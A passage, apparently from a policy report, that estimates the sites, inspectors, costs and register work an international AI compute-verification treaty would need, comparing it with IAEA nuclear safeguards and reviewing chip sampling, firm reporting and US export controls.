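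The number of firms is also easier to bound than to count. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million chips at the end of 2025. Dividing this group's holdings by each threshold, as with sites, gives at most 33 owners with 100,000 H100e each, 336 with 10,000, 3,360 with 1,000 and 210,000 with 16. These figures exclude the hyperscalers and other named owners. A regime with a threshold of 100,000 H100e would probably cover a couple of dozen owners, and one with a threshold of 1,000 would cover perhaps hundreds or a few thousand.

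The number of firms with something to report could be several times the number of data centre owners. Some data centres belong jointly to a technology company, a property developer and outside investors. Epoch AI also notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. One site could therefore involve a developer that owns the building, a neocloud that owns the chips, a cloud company that rents them out and an AI company that runs the model.

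### Totals by threshold

The table's main figures use an exponent of 0.85. The compute ranges come from exponents of 1 and 0.7 and do not include uncertainty about the world stock. The numbers of states are guesses based on the evidence above.

| Size threshold (H100e) | Sites | H100e covered | Share of world AI compute | Host states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 | 11 million | 36% (20–52%) | up to 10 |
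| 10,000 | 340 | 19 million | 61% (40–77%) | 10 to 30 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 25 million | 78% (60–90%) | about 55 |
| 100 | 17,000 | 29 million | 91% (80–97%) | more than 55 |
| 16 | 82,000 | 31 million | 98% (96–99%) | most of the world |

The number of large sites is already fairly well known, so a count of clusters below 10,000 H100e would reduce the uncertainty in the table most. Server makers know how many machines they sold to each customer. Even anonymous totals by order size would show whether the exponent of 0.85 holds for small clusters and whether a threshold of 16 H100e would cover tens of thousands of sites or hundreds of thousands. Buyers who place several small orders would make these totals less accurate, but the uncertainty would still be much smaller than it is now.

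Cloud companies could make it easier to count the states each threshold would cover by publishing how much AI compute they have in each region. Customs data show which countries import chips, but not whether those chips are in one large building or a hundred server rooms.

Among the big powers, China has the largest gap in the data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates their number in two ways, from alleged diversions out of the legal supply chain and from resale inside China, and the results overlap but don't match. ChinaTalk suggests requiring American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, which would at least show how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad.

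Even with better counting, the number of small sites would remain uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a small fraction of the world's compute could fall within the margin of error of verification. One per cent of the current stock is 320,000 H100e, enough for 64 hidden sites of 5,000 H100e each, and every published estimate of the world total has a margin of error much larger than 1%.

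## How much inspection each site would need, measured against nuclear safeguards

The estimate depends on both the number of sites and how much inspection each one needs. The closest working comparison is nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA does this in about 190 states and publishes enough figures to work out the effort per location.

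### What the IAEA does in a year

In 2023 the IAEA made 3,136 field verifications at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, and its staff spent 14,302 days in the field. A field verification is a visit to inspect nuclear material, to check that a building matches its declared design, or to look at a place at short notice. The "other locations" are places such as university laboratories that hold small amounts of material. Dividing the totals gives:

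visits per location a year = 3,136 ÷ 1,367 ≈ 2.3

field days per location a year = 14,302 ÷ 1,367 ≈ 10.5

The IAEA made more than 3,000 visits to over 1,300 locations in 2024. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 visits, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

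The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) counts travel and rest days as field days, along with design checks and short-notice visits. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted IAEA document that a law blog published, lists 8,511 field days and 4,115 person-days of inspection in 67 states and Taiwan, a ratio of a little under half. Australia took 62 field days for 20 days of inspection, while Lithuania took 127 for 88. If the overall ratio held everywhere, 10.5 field days would be about five inspector-days per location. The hypothetical regime of quarterly visits by three people for two days would need 24 inspector-days per site, nearly five times as many.

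At the end of 2019, the Department of Safeguards had 754 regular staff, including 269 inspectors. The inspectors averaged about 49 field days each and presumably spent much of the rest of the year preparing visits, writing reports and training. For every inspector, the department employed nearly two other people, such as analysts, technicians and laboratory staff. By 2023 the department had 848 staff, but that figure may include temporary staff, whom the 2019 figure excludes.

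The IAEA's regular safeguards budget was €162 million in 2023, and other contributions added €28 million. Between 2019 and 2023 the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose 9%, after rising 31% in the previous decade, and the number of locations rose 3%. Field days rose from about 13,100 in 2019 to over 14,500 in 2021, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and then levelled off. The IAEA says its funding has not kept pace with the amount of material and the number of facilities.

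Member states have not made up the difference. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification. The secretariat had proposed a budget that rose with prices, but members agreed to hold it at the 2025 level in cash terms, which cut the proposal for the whole agency by 3.8% a year. The agency also ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after members responded. A compute inspectorate that relied on annual contributions could face the same problem while its workload grew much faster.

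### The same effort at data centres

The table applies the 2023 ratios to three possible numbers of compute sites. It assumes inspectors would average 49 field days a year, and total staff and spending would scale with the number of locations.

| Compute sites | Field days a year | Multiple of the IAEA's load | Inspectors | All staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,200 | 0.4 | 110 | 310 | €70 million |
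| 5,000 | 52,000 | 3.7 | 1,100 | 3,100 | €700 million |
| 50,000 | 520,000 | 37 | 11,000 | 31,000 | €7 billion |

A regime for sites above 10,000 H100e, of which there are an estimated 340, would be smaller than the table's top row and smaller than the agency that already inspects nuclear plants. A threshold of 1,000 H100e would put the regime between the top two rows, and MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e would make it larger than the last row. The €7 billion in the last row is about 16 times the IAEA's regular budget for all its work, including cancer treatment and reactor safety.

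These estimates assume a lot of equipment. In 2023 the IAEA had 1,376 cameras at nuclear sites, verified 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Without this equipment, inspectors would have to visit more often. So the IAEA already works the way supporters of monitoring instruments want, and it still makes about 3,000 visits a year.

The equipment needs a budget and staff of its own. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the safeguards department had 55,600 registered items in June 2025, at a total cost of more than €259 million. Equipping 5,000 compute sites at the same cost per location would cost about €950 million. Installing and maintaining the IAEA's field equipment took 1,133 days of work on site in 2019, not counting travel. The IAEA expects that replacing its equipment will cost more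 from the late 2020s than members have usually contributed for it.

### Why some sites get far more visits

The average is 10.5 field days, but the number varies greatly between sites. The 2019 report breaks down inspection work by type of facility in the 67 states and Taiwan.

| Type of facility | Number | Number inspected in 2019 | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
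| Enrichment plants | 5 | 5 | 344 | 69 |
| Reprocessing plants | 10 | 7 | 455 | 46 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 27 | 21 | 804 | 30 |
| Separate storage sites | 121 | 82 | 658 | 5.4 |
| Power reactors | 220 | 174 | 1,069 | 4.9 |
| Research reactors | 105 | 52 | 289 | 2.8 |
| Locations with small amounts of material | 502 | 64 | 108 | 0.2 |

An enrichment plant took about 14 times as much inspection as a power reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Reactor fuel arrives in large assemblies that inspectors can count, and it stays in the core or a cooling pond for years. Inspectors visited only 64 of the 502 locations with small amounts of material.

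The IAEA sets its inspection effort by how much nuclear material a state would need for a weapon and how fast the state could use it. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The timeliness goal, which is how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

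The IAEA also adjusts its effort to each state. Its analysts work out the routes by which a state could obtain a bomb's worth of material and estimate how long each would take. They class routes of two years or less as near-term, two to five years as medium-term, and anything longer as long-term. Shorter routes, and routes that involve more sensitive material, get more frequent and intensive checks. If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activity anywhere in a state, it can visit the declared sites less often. It did this in 70 states in 2023.

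As a result, a few states account for most of the cost. In 2019 the IAEA could assign about €125 million of its spending to particular states. Japan cost €20.3 million, and Japan, Iran, Canada, Germany and South Korea together accounted for nearly half. Dozens of states with little or no nuclear material cost €26,000 each. Bangladesh, which had two facilities, cost €158,000, and Ghana, which had one, cost €192,000.

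At those rates, a hundred states with one or two modest sites each might cost only €10 million to €20 million a year. But the low rates depend on there being very little to inspect, and many of the states with the lowest costs have simplified agreements that suspend most of the checks. The figures also leave out what each state spends on its own reporting. Still, they suggest that adding states costs little compared with adding large or sensitive sites.

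### How often inspectors would have to come

A compute regime could set its effort in the same way. The training threshold would take the place of the significant quantity, and the time a cluster needs to reach it would take the place of the time needed to make a bomb. If inspectors had to come at least once in the time that a banned run would take:

visits per site a year = 365 ÷ days the site needs to reach the ban

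At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100 H100e needs 117 days to reach their ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so it would need about three visits a year. A cluster of 1,000 would need more than 30, and a cluster of 10,000 would need one almost every day. For comparison, the IAEA's shortest timeliness goal is a month.

Under this rule, the total number of visits depends on how much compute the regime covers and hardly at all on how owners divide it among sites. A site ten times larger could finish a banned run ten times faster, so it would need ten times as many visits. The world's stock of about 32 million H100e could perform roughly 10^30 FLOP a year, enough for a million runs at 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have to make a million visits a year. Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require 10,000, about three times as many as the IAEA makes.

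Lowering the training threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP therefore multiplies the inspection load by 100, a larger effect than any plausible error in the number of sites above 1,000 H100e. With a ban at 10^26 FLOP, a regime could inspect most sites on an IAEA-style schedule. For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100e would take nearly four months to reach the threshold, so it would need three visits a year. With a ban at 10^24 FLOP, visits would be impractical for any site above about 1,000 H100e.

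The rule also makes inspection look easier than it would be, because it rests on the assumption that a visit after a training run has finished would reveal the run. An inspector who arrives late can still find that nuclear material is missing, whereas a finished training run leaves the chips where they were.

### Inspectors who live on site

Where visits would have to be nearly continuous, it makes more sense to station inspectors at the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. The thirty Americans at the Votkinsk missile factory were a much larger presence. The table compares the number of inspectors each approach would need, excluding analysts and other support staff.

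| Compute sites | IAEA-style visits | Two residents per site | Thirty residents per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 110 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 50,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 million |

Stationing two resident inspectors at each site would take about nine times as many inspectors as sending visitors, but if each resident worked 220 days a year, a site would get 440 inspector-days instead of five. Residents lose little time to travel, whereas a visiting IAEA inspector does perhaps 25 days of actual inspection a year. At that rate, two residents would replace more than two visiting inspectors at any site that needs more than about 50 inspector-days a year. Enrichment plants, at 69, already exceed that. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings from residents, because visiting inspectors also do analysis at headquarters that someone would still have to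 do.

Two residents cannot watch a site around the clock, because keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for shifts, weekends and leave. Thirty people could fill six such posts. At a site with 100,000 H100e, a run that broke a 10^24 FLOP ban could start and finish while both residents were asleep. They would have to rely on cameras and network records for the hours they missed, and their main job would be to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

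A regime could also match its methods to the size of the site. It could station thirty inspectors at each of the 42 sites above 100,000 H100e (about 1,260 inspectors), station two at each of the 300 or so sites between 10,000 and 100,000 (about 600), and send visiting inspectors to the roughly 2,100 sites between 1,000 and 10,000 (about 450). The total of about 2,300 is more than eight times the IAEA's 269, and the regime would cover about 78% of the world's AI compute. If the largest sites had only two resident inspectors each, the total would fall to around 1,100. The visits would work only with a ban near 10^26 FLOP.

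### What makes data centres harder to inspect

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. At plants that process nuclear material in bulk, the IAEA compares what came in, what went out and what remains, and tests whether any gap is larger than measurement error would explain. Counting AI chips gives no comparable check on how the owner used them.

If a regime checked only that chips stayed in place, a data centre would need about as much inspection as a reactor or a storage site, roughly five inspector-days a year. If it also checked what the chips computed, the better comparison is an enrichment plant, because the same equipment does both permitted and forbidden work. At 69 inspector-days per site, the load would be nearly 14 times the average used in the first table. Even the enrichment comparison may understate the work, because an inspector can test a sample of uranium to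 see whether it is suitable for a weapon, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is dangerous.

Data centres also change constantly, as operators replace failed chips, rewire servers and install new generations of hardware every year or two. In 2019, by contrast, 77% of the nuclear material under safeguards, measured in significant quantities, was plutonium inside reactor cores or used fuel. Much of it sits in ponds or casks that nobody needs to open, so inspectors can seal a container and later check the seal. Technicians would have to break a seal on a server rack each time they needed to reach a chip, and an inspector would have to replace it.

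The number of locations under safeguards grew by about 3% in four years. The number of sites above 10,000 H100e would more than double in one year if the chip stock kept growing at its recent rate. The IAEA can plan its staffing around reactors that take years to build, whereas a compute inspectorate would have to expand while still working out its methods.

The regime would also have to work mainly in the countries that the IAEA inspects least. The five nuclear-weapon states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily, and in 2023 the IAEA applied them at only ten facilities across all five. Yet the United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute. The IAEA's averages come mostly from other countries, so they are weak evidence of how much inspection American and Chinese sites would need. In Britain, another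 nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA made 37 inspections at four facilities in 2024, according to the national regulator, ONR. That is about nine inspections per facility, four times the worldwide average.

Rivalry between the United States and China could multiply the visits further. If both countries and the international body each sent their own teams, as MIRI's draft would allow, each site would need three times as many inspectors. Joint teams would avoid some of this increase, but negotiations over who was on them would take longer.

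### What makes data centres easier to inspect

Some differences from nuclear safeguards reduce the work. Chips are separate objects, often with serial numbers, so an inspector can identify one without a laboratory. The IAEA, by contrast, collected about 1,200 environmental and nuclear-material samples in 2023, and its laboratory network has 26 qualified members besides the IAEA's own laboratories. Data centres also aren't radioactive, whereas in 2019 the IAEA checked over 29,000 items for contamination and issued about 15,000 pieces of protective equipment. A compute regime could do without nearly all of this.

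On-chip location checks, in which a chip responds to a signal from a server, have no nuclear equivalent. If inspectors needed only to confirm that declared chips had stayed in place, these checks could reduce visits well below the IAEA's average, provided that both sides trusted the cryptographic keys.

Chip ageing creates inspection work because owners keep replacing their stock. But an old chip eventually becomes too slow and power-hungry to matter much, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. The IAEA has to keep checking closed nuclear plants until it confirms that they are fully decommissioned. A compute regime could probably stop checking its oldest chips, although better algorithms would keep them useful for longer and delay when it could safely do so.

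Together, these differences from nuclear safeguards seem to reduce the inspection needed for a regime that only tracks chips and increase it, perhaps tenfold or more, for one that polices training. Most of the extra work would be at the largest sites, where the number of inspectors is easiest to control and the cost is smallest relative to the value of the equipment.

### Hiring and paying inspectors

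Trained inspectors may be harder to find than funding. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course. Eleven completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025. If a compute inspectorate trained two classes of that size each year and nobody left, it would take five years to reach 110 inspectors and 50 years to reach 1,100. A new body could run much larger classes, since the IAEA's are sized for an agency that is barely growing, but it would need instructors and places to practise. The IAEA held 34 of its 78 safeguards courses outside Vienna that year, mainly at nuclear facilities that member states made available. Data-centre owners would have to open their sites for training in a similar way.

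Pay would be a bigger obstacle than it is for the IAEA. Its inspectors typically join at P-3, a mid-level professional grade in the United Nations system, and leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much. Nuclear inspectors have specialised skills too, but fewer employers compete for them. Staff costs were 71% of safeguards spending in 2019, so higher pay would raise the total almost in step:

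cost multiple = 0.29 + 0.71 × pay multiple

If average pay had to triple, the inspectorate would cost about 2.4 times as much, raising the annual cost of the 5,000-site regime from €700 million to €1.7 billion. If only a quarter of the staff needed triple pay, the cost would rise by about 36%. The second case seems more realistic, because technicians can count chips, check seals and maintain cameras, while judging a training run requires people who could have done the training themselves.

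Inspectors with the necessary technical skills are scarce. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so an inspectorate that needed even 500 such people would be seeking the equivalent of a tenth of that workforce. Many candidates would have worked for, or hold shares in, the companies they were inspecting. States could lend staff, as they already do to the IAEA, whose safeguards department had 26 cost-free experts at the end of 2019. But each government would want to approve the inspectors who entered its most valuable data centres, and Beijing might refuse an engineer whom Washington trusted.

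## What a chip register and firm reporting would involve

Inspectors also need an accurate chip register to check against, and the work of keeping one depends on how often each chip's entry must be updated.

### One chip from factory to destruction

An AI chip starts as one of many processors printed on a silicon wafer. Other plants cut up the wafer, join each processor to its memory and test the result. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for monitoring AI training by inspecting random chips, notes that these later steps are less concentrated than the printing. Shavit therefore wants secure transport between plants and would make the last holder responsible for anything that goes missing. A factory could also report good chips as rejects, which is presumably one reason the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor testing as well as printing.

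From then on, the chip would need these entries:

| Event | What the entry records | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, type, factory | Chipmaker |
| Sale | New owner | Seller |
| Delivery | Sender, route, receiver | Seller and buyer |
| Installation | Site, and links to other chips | Data-centre operator |
| Later move or resale | 14 days' notice, approval, arrival, any new owner | Owner |
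| Failure | Date, and where the broken chip is stored | Operator |
| Destruction | Certificate from the international technical body | Owner, under supervision |

States would have to collect the entries from firms in time to meet the draft's deadlines of 120 days for the first register and 90 days for each update.

The draft does not list the owner among the register's contents. Shavit's version links each chip's serial number to its owner and is updated when the chip is resold or damaged. Recording the owner matters, Belfield explains, because making the latest holder responsible for a diverted chip gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customers.

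The draft's register also tracks clusters rather than individual chips. If a university sells eight H100s from a covered cluster to a small firm, it gives notice of the transfer, and the chips then drop off the register because eight is below the threshold of 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and every sale but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to be missing after states have catalogued the covered clusters. Keeping those eight entries open under the new owner's name would add little burden, though, and an analyst could then notice if one buyer collected a hundred chips from a dozen sellers.

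### How many entries a year

The current stock of about 32 million H100e is perhaps 20 million physical chips, if the average chip counts as 1.6 H100e. If the stock again grows 2.6-fold in a year, it will gain about 51 million H100e. That would be another 20 million chips if the newer ones average 2.5 H100e each.

Failure rates are uncertain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. That is only about five chips a year, so chance could have doubled the rate. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 5%. It multiplied the A100's specified failure rate by five because chips in an older supercomputer had failed about five times as often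 as specified. The table uses both rates. The share of installed chips that move each year is a guess.

| Event | Chips a year | Entries per chip | Entries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips made, sold, delivered and installed | 20 million | 4 | 80 million |
| Installed chips moved (5% of stock) | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Chips that fail and are destroyed, at 0.45% | 90,000 | 2 | 180,000 |
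| Chips that fail and are destroyed, at 5% | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |

The total is 82 to 84 million entries a year, plus 20 million at the start for existing chips. New chips account for at least 95% of the yearly entries. The draft lets its executive council cap production at roughly what is needed to replace ageing chips. If that meant 4 million chips a year, the yearly total would fall to about 20 million or less.

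A year's register entries would fit on a laptop, taking up about 83 gigabytes at a thousand characters each. Most of the labour would go into resolving errors. If one entry in a thousand was wrong and each error took an analyst an hour to resolve, the regime would need about 47 analysts. If one in a hundred was wrong, it would need about 470, more than the IAEA's 269 inspectors.

Approvals would take longer to handle than register entries. If new chips travel in batches of 500 and each batch makes four journeys between the factory and the data centre, there would be 160,000 transfer notices a year, or about 440 a day. The draft presumes approval for sales between members, so software could clear most notices, but any left unread would hold up a shipment.

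Existing registers mostly collect reports after the event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's National Source Tracking System follows strong radioactive sources, such as those used to irradiate blood, by serial number. Licensed holders must report by the end of the next working day when they make, send, receive, dismantle or dispose of one, and they check their full list once a year. The system covers tens of thousands of sources, so a register of 20 million chips would be several hundred times longer. Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, states report each month's changes in their nuclear material within 30 days of the month's end. Because these reports come after the event, an authority can process them without stopping anyone's work.

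The 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons is a precedent for keeping part of a register secret. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared weapons sites under a classified side agreement. A full list of the world's AI chips would help spies and, in a crisis, missile planners choose targets, so states would probably insist on similar secrecy.

If chips last five years, the 20 million sold in the coming year would need destruction certificates in the early 2030s. CNAS allows up to 10 minutes of staff time to check one chip. At 10 minutes each, checking 20 million chips would take about 1,900 people a full year. Destroying chips by the truckload would greatly reduce the work, but a supervisor would still need to confirm that the truck held real chips.

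### Chips sold before the register existed

Registering a chip at the factory is much easier than finding one sold three years ago. To meet the 120-day deadline, states would have to register the existing 20 million chips at an average of about 167,000 a day. Big cloud companies could upload their own inventories, but chips that passed through resellers would be harder to trace.

Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro or through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that following the full paper trail of every exported chip is not feasible, partly because American officials would need access to foreign companies' records. A treaty could provide that access, but old records might still be missing or false. American export files show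 how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are on site now.

A register could at least measure what was missing:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips registered − chips certified as destroyed

The number of unaccounted-for chips should stay near zero for chips made after the register started, and a rise would point to a recent batch and its last holder. For older chips, the number would count smuggled chips together with loose ones and those that owners threw away before anybody issued certificates. If 1% of the existing stock were unaccounted for, that would be 200,000 chips, and the register could not show how many still worked.

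This problem would be smaller if the register started from an earlier date. In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, into China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives the same researchers' estimate for 2024, which is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

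Scher and colleagues suggest that chipmakers could find old chips without searching for them by bundling location tracking with security patches that owners want anyway. Owners could decline the update, and a state could probably defeat the tracking, so this would mainly find chips whose owners had nothing to hide or had not thought about it.

### How many chips an inspector checks

About 300 random checks can expose a 1% gap in a register because each check has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is there, so the chance that *n* checks all miss the gap is 0.99^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip:

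*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, so 299 checks

This assumes a very large site. At a small site, each check noticeably reduces the number of chips left to examine, so an inspector needs fewer checks.

| Chips on the site's register | Missing chips (1%) | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 299 |

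At 10 minutes each, 299 checks take about 50 hours, or six inspector-days. Three inspectors could do that in two days, whether the site held 10,000 chips or a million. The work of checking registers therefore grows with the number of sites rather than the number of chips, except at the smallest sites, where inspectors have to check nearly every chip.

But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a dangerous cluster, so CNAS fixes the number of missing chips instead of the percentage and treats all chips as one pool:

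checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

Here *p* is the required confidence, *N* the number of missing chips to detect and *S* the total stock. In CNAS's example, detecting 10,000 missing chips with 90% confidence in a stock of 1 million export-controlled chips takes 229 checks. With today's 20 million chips, the same test takes about 4,600 checks, or 9,200 a year if inspectors repeat it every six months. CNAS put the fixed costs at about $10.8 million a year, mostly for 33 staff, and added $200 for each check. At those prices, 9,200 checks would bring the annual total to about $12.7 million, a small fraction of the IAEA's safeguards budget.

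The programme is that cheap because owners send in their chips and inspectors don't have to travel. CNAS proposes picking serial numbers from the register every two weeks and having the owners post those chips to the nearest American trade office. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, which is too short to bring a chip back from a distant country. The burden on owners would be light, because the programme would remove one chip in 2,000 each year, and operators already replace nine in 2,000 at the supercomputing centre's failure rate.

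MIRI's draft would need an exemption to allow this, because it requires 14 days' notice before any chip moves. Some newer hardware may also be harder to send by post. The draft lists a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips, as a covered cluster. Removing a chip from one of these racks is probably more disruptive than pulling a card from an ordinary server.

Sampling can also test how chips were used, but it takes many more checks. In Shavit's plan, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspector who finds a fingerprint from a banned run has caught the owner. The number of chips to check each month is:

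checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips in the run × chance that a chip saved a fingerprint)

A run of 10^26 FLOP completed within a month would occupy about 0.12% of the world's current chips, on Shavit's assumption that they work at full speed. Each of those chips would have a 95% chance of having saved a fingerprint. To detect the run with 90% confidence, inspectors would need to check about 2,000 chips a month, or 24,000 a year. A run at the 10^24 FLOP limit of MIRI's ban would occupy a hundredth of that share, so inspectors would need to check a hundred times more chips, about 2.4 million a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so detection would take about 24 inspectors at 10^26 FLOP and 2,400 at 10^24.

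Fingerprints from the first 10^26 FLOP of a training run don't prove a violation, because the owner could have legally stopped there, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors could close this gap by setting their threshold at half the limit, but that would double the number of checks. The scheme also needs chips that save these fingerprints reliably, and Shavit thinks inspectors would have to exempt some chips at first because nobody can yet distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

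### How an owner could defeat the sample

The formula works only if the owner doesn't know which chips the inspector will choose. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 1% of a site's chips to a hidden building nearby. A sample of 299 would contain about three of them. An owner who got the list a day early could pass the inspection by returning only those three. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times, with inspectors naming the chips by their unique identifiers. Drawing the list after the inspectors have arrived and sealed the exits would be safer still.

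An owner could also change the records after learning which chips are in the sample, for example by reporting that a missing chip had failed the week before. To prevent this, the site could send the technical body a hash of its inventory before inspectors draw the sample. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The technical body could then tell whether anyone had changed the inventory after the hash was sent.

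Fake hardware is a more serious problem, and it has apparently already been used. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the indictment alleges that dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers replaced equipment that had already gone, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore have the chip switched on, verify its identity using its built-in key, and check the identity of the people showing them round.

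Broken chips can't do that, and they would pile up in storerooms while they waited for the certified destruction the draft calls for. At a 5% annual failure rate, a site with 10,000 chips would collect 500 broken ones a year, enough to hide a diversion five times as large as the one the 299 checks are meant to detect. More frequent destruction visits would shrink the pile but add work.

Inspectors may also need to check more chips if they save time by checking whole servers. If the owner has taken 1% of the servers, each with all its chips, opening 38 eight-chip servers gives only a 32% chance of finding a gap, even though it covers 304 chips. Inspectors would have to open 299 servers for a 95% chance.

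Honest mistakes can also cause false alarms. If 0.5% of a site's entries are wrong because technicians swapped chips and forgot to log it, a sample of 299 will turn up at least one discrepancy 78% of the time, so most such sites would fail a test that allowed no errors. Inspectors would need to accept a few mismatches, which means checking more chips to keep the same chance of catching a cheat.

Several owners could also collude, each lending a small share of its chips to one forbidden project so that no single site looked suspicious. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single owner and sampling from the world's chips together, which only an international body with access to every member's register could do.

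### What firms would have to report

AI developers rent most of their chips, so the company that registers the chips is often not the one that reports on the models.

Current laws put reporting duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or one day if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. A developer covered by all three laws could have to report one serious incident to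 three authorities, each with its own deadline.

None of these laws requires developers to list their chips or say where they are, so a register would have to start from scratch. American export rules come closer, because foreign data centres with special approval to buy controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. That is half as often as the draft treaty would require.

MIRI's draft would add reports on training. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state must report the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The required report does not include chip serial numbers, and the register does not include the renter's name. Unless the report and the register both named the cluster, analysts could not easily match a reported run to the chips that performed it.

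These training reports could take more work than the register. The world's chips can perform about 10^30 FLOP a year. If 1% of that went into permitted runs averaging 10^23 FLOP, there would be 100,000 runs a year. An American and a Chinese inspector must approve each run. If each spent a day on it, the work would take 200,000 inspector-days, or about 900 inspectors working 220 days a year. The 1% is a guess, and a ban on most training research would reduce it, but even a tenth of that load would occupy about 90 inspectors.

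Shavit's plan would also require developers to keep a training transcript for every run on a sampled chip, even small runs, because a fingerprint alone doesn't show how large the run was. The transcript includes the data, the settings and saved copies of the model, and each saved copy can take up terabytes. Shavit expects companies to accept a cost of 1% of their training budget much more readily than 20%.

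Scher and Thiergart describe a further kind of record, compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors verify the log, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned run. At the speeds MIRI's draft assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100e has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year, so its owner would have to account for about 97% of them. The figure rises to 99.7% for a cluster of 10,000 and 99.97% for one of 100,000. At a large site, ordinary idle time and crashed jobs could easily exceed the hours allowed to go unexplained, unless the owner could prove that the chips were idle. Under Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the owner of the 10,000-chip cluster could leave almost a third of its hours unexplained.

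## Where inspection and control regimes have stopped being workable

No government has yet run a chip register or accounted for a data centre's computing hour by hour, so the workloads above are estimates. But governments have run, or nearly agreed on, other regimes for monitoring many sites in many countries. Five of these fell well short of what their designers wanted, for different reasons.

### American controls on AI chips

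The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and checks where they end up. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it announced the AI Diffusion Rule to ration AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while the Bureau would normally refuse licenses for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Most of the world fell between these groups, and each country there had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau's measure of computing power. That is about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

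The cap was looser than it sounds, because 50,000 H100s in one cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days at the speeds assumed in MIRI's draft. Under the rule, models trained with that much compute were considered sensitive enough to need export licences.

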